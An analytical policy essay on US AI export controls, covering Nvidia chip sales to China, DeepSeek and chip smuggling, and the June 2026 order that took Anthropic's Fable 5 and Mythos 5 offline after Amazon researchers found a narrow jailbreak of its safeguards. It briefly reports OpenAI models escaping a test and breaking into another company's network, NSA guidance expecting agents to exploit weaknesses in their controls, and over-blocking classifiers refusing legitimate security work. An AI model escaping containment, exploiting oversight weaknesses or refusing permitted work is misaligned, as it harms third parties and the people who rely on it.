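US officials called Nvidia's H20 chip dangerous in April, then agreed in July to resume sales in exchange for magnets, so people may reasonably doubt that the officials meant the warning. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called the decision to resume sales "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's own policy, according to *Nvidia’s resumption of H20 chip sales*.

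But the administration could have believed in the danger and still wanted the magnets more. Fighter aircraft and missiles contain rare-earth magnets, so officials were partly trading one security interest for another. Suppose a company is 80 percent sure that officials really consider the H20 dangerous. It might estimate a 20 percent chance that they would trade the restriction away if they do, and a 70 percent chance if they don't. After the trade, the company should be about 53 percent sure that they consider the chip dangerous. That is a large drop, but it doesn't show that the warning was insincere. The trade mainly shows that officials valued the restriction less than what they expected to get for it.

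The United States traded away controls several times. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended for one year a rule against subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, after trade talks in which China suspended new limits on rare earths (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*). In February 2026 the Defense Department updated its list of Chinese military companies, then immediately deleted the update without explanation. It issued a similar update in June, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List* (2026). That month, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that a committee of US agencies had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the export blacklist in 2025, but that the administration had held off listing them for fear of angering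 Beijing.

After this, a company has good reason to discount an official's statement that a particular sale would endanger the country, but less reason to discount the evidence about China's military, because that evidence no longer depends on what officials say.

### The claim that DeepSeek helps China's military

*DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, quotes an unnamed senior State Department official who said in June 2025 that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said this went beyond letting the military use models that anyone can download. The official also said DeepSeek shared user data with China's surveillance system, was mentioned more than 150 times in military procurement records, and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast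 Asia to get restricted chips. Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and the official would not say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls. Nvidia replied that its own review showed DeepSeek using lawfully acquired H800s.

Outsiders could check the part about procurement. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, October 2025) reported dozens of notices from the previous six months in which the Chinese military asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The military's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share, though the most sensitive purchases presumably never appear there. Private companies won most of the contracts. Chinese military researchers were divided, and some complained that a smaller DeepSeek model could suggest overly aggressive targets.

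In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick drew on thousands of AI-related notices from three years. One, from March 2025, was for a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". Another was for using DeepSeek to help control groups of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a military laboratory requested sixteen H100s, which it could not legally import.

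These records support the general claim that China's military wants DeepSeek's models and American chips. They don't establish that DeepSeek willingly helps the military, because a contractor can download its models without asking. They also record requests, not deliveries. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot tell how many American chips the military uses, and many notices require Chinese technology. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) also found military affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips.

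The sixteen chips the laboratory requested fit in two servers, which border inspections can't reliably stop. The controls could matter more for a civilian laboratory that wants to train a leading model, because it needs thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide. The military can then use that model, so the better argument for the controls is that they slow down Chinese AI in general. The bureau has come close to saying so. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes rules from December 2024, which restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI.

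In February 2026, an unnamed senior official made a second claim, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, a newer generation of Nvidia chips that Washington has never allowed into China, according to Arab News. The official would not say how the government knew, and added that DeepSeek would probably remove the technical signs of the chips' use. That may be true, but it means that a model without such signs would not count against the claim. US analysts reasoned similarly when they dismissed a wall in Iraq as a trick. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) offers some support, having already relayed a report that smugglers dismantled Blackwell servers abroad and shipped them to China. But that report also relied on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't tell whether they were independent of the official's.

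### What prosecutions revealed about smuggling

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Two criminal cases soon undercut that claim. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including the server, that would be nearly 13,000 chips.

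Prosecutions show that smuggling happens but not how much goes undetected. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to work from scattered evidence of sales. If the Super Micro charges are true, the bottom of the range looks too low for 2025.

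### Measuring the effects

The largest measured gap between the United States and China is in computing power. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compiled public data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that about 75 percent of their computing power was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their supercomputers. A supercomputer's location also doesn't show who is renting it.

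Chinese and American models are much closer. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale and measures how long Chinese models take to reach each level American models have reached. It put the average delay since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that DeepSeek's V4 model was about eight months behind. A month later, officials told the center to stop publishing. These figures don't isolate the effect of the chip controls, because Chinese companies can also rent chips, smuggle them, or train their models on American models' answers.

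China's own chip production is the most disputed figure. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The market researcher IDC later estimated that Huawei shipped about 800,000. Shipments can exceed production because Huawei could draw on stock, including more than two million chip components that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for it through an intermediary. But anyone who relied on Kessler's figure would have underestimated what Chinese customers could buy. IDC estimated that Chinese suppliers had about 41 percent of their home market in 2025.

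Chip counts overstate Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's chips are weaker. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's total output in 2025 had 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. He expected that share to fall to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, as Nvidia's chips improved faster.

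The cost of export controls to American companies depends on whether they can sell the chips to other customers. After the US restricted H20 sales to China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly because it had made and ordered chips for China that few others wanted (Nvidia, 2025). It forecast $15 billion in lost revenue, according to The Sun Malaysia. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports two views of the 2026 rule on data centres. The investment bank Jefferies forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, while Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Kress had an interest in reassuring investors, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $96 billion, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales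 of AI computing products for data centres in China. During a shortage, a ban on selling to one customer mostly changes who gets the chips, but the same ban would cost much more if demand fell.

### Did the controls slow China or speed it up?

People who think the controls worked emphasise computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese factories also struggle to make good chips in quantity without the best foreign machines.

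Critics, including Huang, reply that the controls gave Huawei a protected market and pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Cheung and Lau found Chinese military researchers praising DeepSeek because it runs on Huawei's less advanced chips. But China had been spending heavily on its chip industry since 2014, so the controls can't have started that effort.

The H200 decision was a rough test of Lutnick's idea that China would become dependent on American chips if it could buy them. The United States offered a much better chip than the H20, but for months almost nobody in China took delivery. A Commerce Department official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*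 (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler still described the quantity as very small in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending October 25, but it announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. Around 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in.

Supporters of the controls can cite this result as evidence that China wants independence whatever the United States does, so selling it chips gains no influence. Critics can answer that China might have kept buying if the controls had not shown it the danger of depending on American suppliers. Chinese officials' spending since 2014 weakens the critics' argument, because it suggests that they were not content with foreign chips even before 2022.

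Supporters of the controls should concede if China begins making AI chips that match Nvidia's in both quality and total computing power, or if its companies catch up with the best American models without smuggled or rented chips. Critics should concede if Huawei remains a few percent of Nvidia's size for several more years while Chinese models fall further behind American ones. The rule on data centres may help settle the dispute, because the gap between the models should widen in 2027 if rented chips have been keeping Chinese companies close to the frontier.

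Nobody could design such a test for most secret warnings. It is possible here because the controls apply to chips, which people have to manufacture, ship, plug in and power, and each step leaves a trace. A ban on an AI model applies to the finished product, which someone can copy in minutes without leaving any record at a border. Chip controls also affect foreign buyers first, and Nvidia can offer the chips to someone else, while a company that has to take a model offline immediately cuts off its own customers.

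## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later because of an export control order. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

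The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing could use Mythos for defensive work. Fable was meant for the general public, so the company added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look useful to hackers. A jailbreak is a way past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

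### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable and had heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In a Reuters report published by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had also helped test Fable and approved its release.

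On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it would not describe.

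At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, whether abroad or in the United States, and made no exception for its own staff. Lutnick did not order a shutdown, and Americans could in principle have kept using the models. But the order took effect immediately, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m., it had cut off access for everyone.

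### How export law reached a person typing a question

Export law mostly concerns things that leave the country, but Lutnick's order combined four legal tools to cover people using a model on Anthropic's own servers.

1. **The private letter.** Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, as the Commerce Department had done with Nvidia's chips in 2022, so he did not have to publish a rule or invite comments first.
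2. **The military-intelligence rule.** The department may send such a letter if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* names China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, and also covers a few others, such as Iran and North Korea. Officials start from a presumption that they will refuse a licence.
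3. **Interim controls.** A 2018 law lets the department temporarily control emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
4. **Deemed exports.** If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the foreigner's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreigners.

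The second tool fits the order badly. The rule concerns work on weapons and other military equipment for organisations such as Russia's GRU, but Lutnick's order also covered a Canadian programmer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of rule odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground. "Is informed" letters usually name particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the letters as a fairly regular tool for chip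 exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Lawyers disagree most about whether using a model remotely is an export. The user receives the model's answers, but its weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that remote use of software was not an export unless the user also received the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the Commerce Department lacked the power to do so.

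The government has two possible replies. The first is that access may eventually give away much of the technology, because a foreign company can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard essay answers this with an analogy to export rules, which don't treat the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

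The other reply is that some answers may be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build a hacking tool. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds this arguable. But it would justify blocking only dangerous answers, rather than all answers to foreigners, unless Fable's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest. The legal question therefore depends partly on disputed facts about the safeguards.

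Rozenshtein also points out that the law most clearly covers the weights, and that a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of them might be the people the company needed to fix the problem.

### The ground in the letter and the concern in public

Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. A Bloomberg report carried by the News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) found that he gave no basis for the need for restrictions. In public, the administration and Anthropic argued almost entirely about the jailbreak.

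Concerns about jailbreaks and foreign spies are compatible, since a spy could use a jailbreak, but they call for different remedies. An American criminal can exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a Russian intelligence officer can, so repairing it is more useful than restricting access by nationality. As for Chinese intelligence, Anthropic already prohibited access from China, and an agent who can pose as a customer from another foreign country can probably pose as an American one.

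One report, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group it was, how it had gained access, or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order.

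This suspicion is the only threat intelligence, in the strict sense, that anyone has publicly connected with the order, and the only public evidence for it is one unnamed person's word. If officials took it seriously, it is hard to see why they didn't tell Anthropic, which could have searched its records and closed the accounts. They may have wanted to protect a source or keep watching the group, but shutting the models down would have alerted the group anyway.

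### Sacks's account and Anthropic's

Anthropic published its account on the night of June 12 in a *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who was formerly in charge of AI policy at the White House, gave the administration's account in a social media post on June 13. The table also draws on what an Anthropic source told Axios.

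| | David Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester found | A jailbreak that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" | A narrow jailbreak that turned up a few minor flaws, all previously known |
| What officials asked for | That the company fix the problem or withdraw the model | That it withdraw both models within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| How the company responded | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused | It explained that other public models could do the same |
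| Why the order followed | Officials issued it reluctantly, after the refusal | Officials misunderstood the finding |

Sacks and Anthropic both had reasons to slant their accounts. Sacks had repeatedly clashed with the company and accused it of using fear of AI to get regulation that suited it. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. Sacks denied that these disputes were connected to the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Anthropic was losing business every day its best models were offline, and it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

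The accounts agree that officials asked for a withdrawal and that Amodei did not consent to one. They differ mainly about how serious the finding was. A third party, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, has seen some of the evidence. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had found flaws by asking the sort of questions that defenders ask. But Anthropic had given her the report, and she signed a public letter against the order.

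Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It announced on June 30 that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one of the flaws, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write that code too.

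If these results are right, Amazon's researchers obtained nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. But the results don't show what a more determined attacker might have obtained. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting flaws. Only safeguards kept Fable's users from using those abilities, so officials could reasonably ask whether one gap in the safeguards meant there were larger ones.

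Anthropic replied that it had expected small gaps. It had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that somebody who got slightly past them would still be far from anything harmful. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, although the company thought someone would probably find one eventually. It also suspected that every AI developer's safeguards had narrow jailbreaks. If so, finding one is only weak evidence of a serious flaw. Suppose officials thought there was a 10 percent chance that Fable's safeguards were seriously weak. If testers always find a narrow jailbreak in weak safeguards and find one in sound safeguards 95 percent of the time, Amazon's discovery should have raised that chance only to about 10.5 percent.

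### Defenders and allies who lost access

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* asking the government to lift the order. More than 40 people had signed by the evening of Sunday, June 14, and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included security executives and researchers at Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. They mainly argued that a model has to recognise insecure code to write secure code, so defenders need the ability that alarmed officials. They asked that any future rules rest on scientific evaluation, come from a democratic rule-making process, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict no more than safety requires.

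Many signatories used such models in their work and had an interest in getting them back, but they were also well qualified to judge the claim. They went further than Anthropic on one point, writing that its Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable could demonstrate that a flaw was real, but that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He added that nobody could give Fable the entire core of the Linux operating system and have it find every security flaw, and that Amazon did not claim to have done so.

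The order made no exception for allied governments and so treated them like adversaries, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also cut off security staff from partner countries. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when it went offline. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. A University of Surrey paper recommends that countries in this position negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

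Access for allies remained uneven afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that by September the EU's cybersecurity agency had begun testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. According to the same article, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute to test. The June order can't fully explain this, because the government had lifted it by then.

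### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On June 23 Legion, a small American company that makes software for trial lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could not recover the ground it was losing to competitors, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. That is probably an exaggeration, since Anthropic's other models still worked. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that the law did not let the department treat remote use as an export.

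No judge decided the question, because Legion dropped the case soon after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Anthropic had challenged the Pentagon's label in court, but it did not challenge this order, and it publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. It had good reason to be polite, since it needed an official's permission to bring the models back online. The government therefore kept its disputed reading of the law without having to defend it in court.

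### What Anthropic agreed to

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and included their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable, which had stayed offline, returned the next day.

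Lutnick's June 30 letter tied the decision to promises by Anthropic. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists three:

1. to look for security risks and report them;
2. to work with the government on how it releases current and future models;
3. to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

Lutnick can bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

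The company also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one did, and such over-blocking can itself weaken security. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five U.S. senators, gives an example. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. That company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because leading American models refused too many of its requests.

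Some of Anthropic's promises resemble the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour, since they would give officials better evidence about future models. But other developers didn't have to make them, and Anthropic made them while its products were offline. Testing under Executive Order 14409 is officially voluntary, but it is not very voluntary if officials can switch off the products of a company that declines it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process (S&P Global, 2026). On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

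### Did the order meet the six premises?

The government had real grounds to believe that a jailbreak existed, and Anthropic doesn't deny it. Amazon was a credible source because it understood the technology and its warning threatened the value of its own investment. The evidence is much weaker for the danger Lutnick cited in his letter, foreign military intelligence.

Speed is the best argument for the order. An attacker who got hold of Mythos's full abilities on a Friday could find serious flaws over the weekend and still know about them after Anthropic repaired the safeguards. Officials couldn't be sure how bad the problem was, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in telling them not to worry. A shutdown is also easy to undo. In the hypothetical licence-rule case, if a real threat had more than about a 13 percent chance of striking early, it was better to act at once and lift the rule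 later if it proved needless than to wait. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, doubted the government's case but warned against assuming that the company will be right next time.

This argument supports a shutdown of a few days better than one of 18 days. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily from the first weekend, and a neutral tester could probably have compared the models within the first week. But Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", so the department did not have to justify each further week.

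How much the order reduced the danger depends on what help attackers could get from rival models. Suppose that the shutdown cost $1 billion and that attackers using the jailbreak would have done $20 billion of damage. If they could get the same help nowhere else, the shutdown might have prevented 90 percent of the damage, and the action threshold would be 1 / (0.9 × 20), or about 6 percent. If they could switch to GPT-5.5, it might have prevented only 5 percent, and the threshold would be 1 / (0.05 × 20), or 100 percent. One official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. But the official was comparing the most each model can do, whereas Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had actually unlocked. The government hasn't published any test of either.

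The order also covered more than the danger justified. Cutting off Mythos is especially hard to defend on the ground that Sacks gave, because its partners were vetted and already had the abilities that Fable's safeguards were hiding, so a jailbreak of Fable gave them nothing new. Only the suspicion about Chinese access could explain cutting off Mythos, and even then officials could have checked the partners one by one. The department could have started with the lighter measure in Lutnick's June 26 letter, a list of approved organisations, since Anthropic already knew who its partners were.

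Officials had good reason not to publish the jailbreak, because attackers could have copied it, but that did not justify keeping the details from Anthropic, the only company that could repair Fable. An Anthropic source said officials gave no details of the threat when they demanded the shutdown, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence by that evening. If the finding came from Amazon's researchers, officials could have sent Anthropic a written description in confidence on Friday morning without exposing any intelligence source.

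Amazon's involvement gave outsiders some reason to take officials' word, but the dispute with the Pentagon made the motive for the order look doubtful, and few people handled it. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but the bureau doesn't need their formal agreement for an "is informed" letter. Skipping the review probably saved time on June 12, but officials could have held one the following week.

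### The facts that would settle the dispute

Six days after the order, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the risk of military-intelligence use, who had tested the models, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to respond. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

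Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, showed what legal powers he had claimed. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had analysed these models itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing unit that officials had told to stop publishing. The only public account of the center's view comes from Anthropic, which says that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of safeguards that officials had treated as inadequate, though they may have reached that view only after the order.

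The most useful missing document is the unit's assessment, with its date. If it predates the letter and shows that the jailbreak unlocked a capability rival models lacked, the order was probably justified for at least the first few days. If the unit tested Fable only afterwards, officials acted on Amazon's report and whatever they had heard about China. A neutral laboratory could also run Amazon's prompts on the other models, which would check Anthropic's claim without using secret intelligence.

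Anthropic's records offered a way to test the suspicion about China, at least for Fable. The company kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched everything customers typed between June 9 and June 12 for Amazon's method. A cleared reviewer could then have compared the results with the government's intelligence. Unless somebody preserved them, the records were due for deletion by mid-July. On August 3, the five senators were still asking the administration what standards it used, what legal powers it relied on, and how a company could answer the evidence against it.

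## The classified US test for frontier models and the proposals to replace it

When Anthropic took Fable offline on June 12, 2026, officials were already designing a more cooperative way to examine new models. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days earlier, after rejecting a draft in May. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model before its release. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and the final order cut the period to 30 days.

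### What the order set up

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave agencies 60 days to create a scheme with four parts:

1. A classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
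3. A developer may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it before the public does. The order is also ambiguous about the director's job. Under a literal reading, the director decides only where the threshold lies, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the job to include deciding which models pass it.

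Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing an AI model. But another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, as saying that developers can decline the program but not the label.

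The benchmark covers only hacking. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should also require tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, and notes that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

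### The framework nobody outside could read

At the start of August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official told Axios that the administration might not publish even unclassified material, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. The criteria and testing methods would go only to developers and researchers who needed them.

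OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the framework's details before officials briefed them on August 4. A company without an invitation would have to decide whether to join the scheme without being able to read it.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". Outsiders could learn little from this, because neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or even confirm that a review took place (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The civil liberties group CDT asked the White House to release the framework, and federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued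 amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In mid-October, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The answer would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

Officials did publish other guidance. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a two-page accord that promises internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The accord creates no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On October 16 the NSA and two civilian agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, according to the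 National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The NSA can evidently discuss AI security in public, though advice on containing an agent reveals less than a test of what the agent can break into.

### Can a developer refuse?

OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, at the government's request, is the best evidence on whether the scheme is really voluntary. Three days later, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described the model as waiting for government approval. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026), the restricted release lasted two weeks, and nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ran out. OpenAI was cooperating with a scheme that officials had not finished writing, since the framework didn't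 exist until August.

OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. But its staged release of GPT-5.6 doesn't prove government pressure. A careful developer might have staged the release anyway, as Anthropic did in April when it limited Mythos to selected defenders without any government order. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in an August proposal for federal rules that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". But officials used legal force only once in the two best-documented cases, Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

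In response, the administration first points to the clause about licences. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the 90-day draft, added that developers could complete a 30-day review without delaying a release. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the export order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

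The official's remark suggests that officials prefer cooperation but are prepared to use force if they don't get it. Suppose that a review would cost a company $100 million in delayed sales, while a shutdown like Anthropic's would cost it $1 billion. The company should agree to the review if refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 10 percentage points. If Sacks is right and the review costs only $10 million in staff time, that threshold falls to one percentage point. Since even a slight threat could persuade companies to accept a cheap review, outsiders couldn't tell from wide participation whether companies welcomed the scheme or feared a shutdown.

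A better test would be whether a developer could refuse the review, release its model and suffer no consequences. Companies needn't disclose whether they took part, so one could already have done this without outsiders noticing. But Jeffrey Kessler, the export control chief, reminded companies of his bureau's powers in July, so the largest American developers could reasonably treat the review as mandatory.

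Even without threats, a voluntary scheme can become an obligation. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects that if most developers join, people may start to treat the review as the standard of care, and a company that stays out will look careless. Officials would then have created a standard without the public comment period that federal rules usually require.

A formal licence might treat developers better than an informal request. De Mooy wants a maximum period for each review, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific law and state their reasons. Developers would also get a written explanation and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

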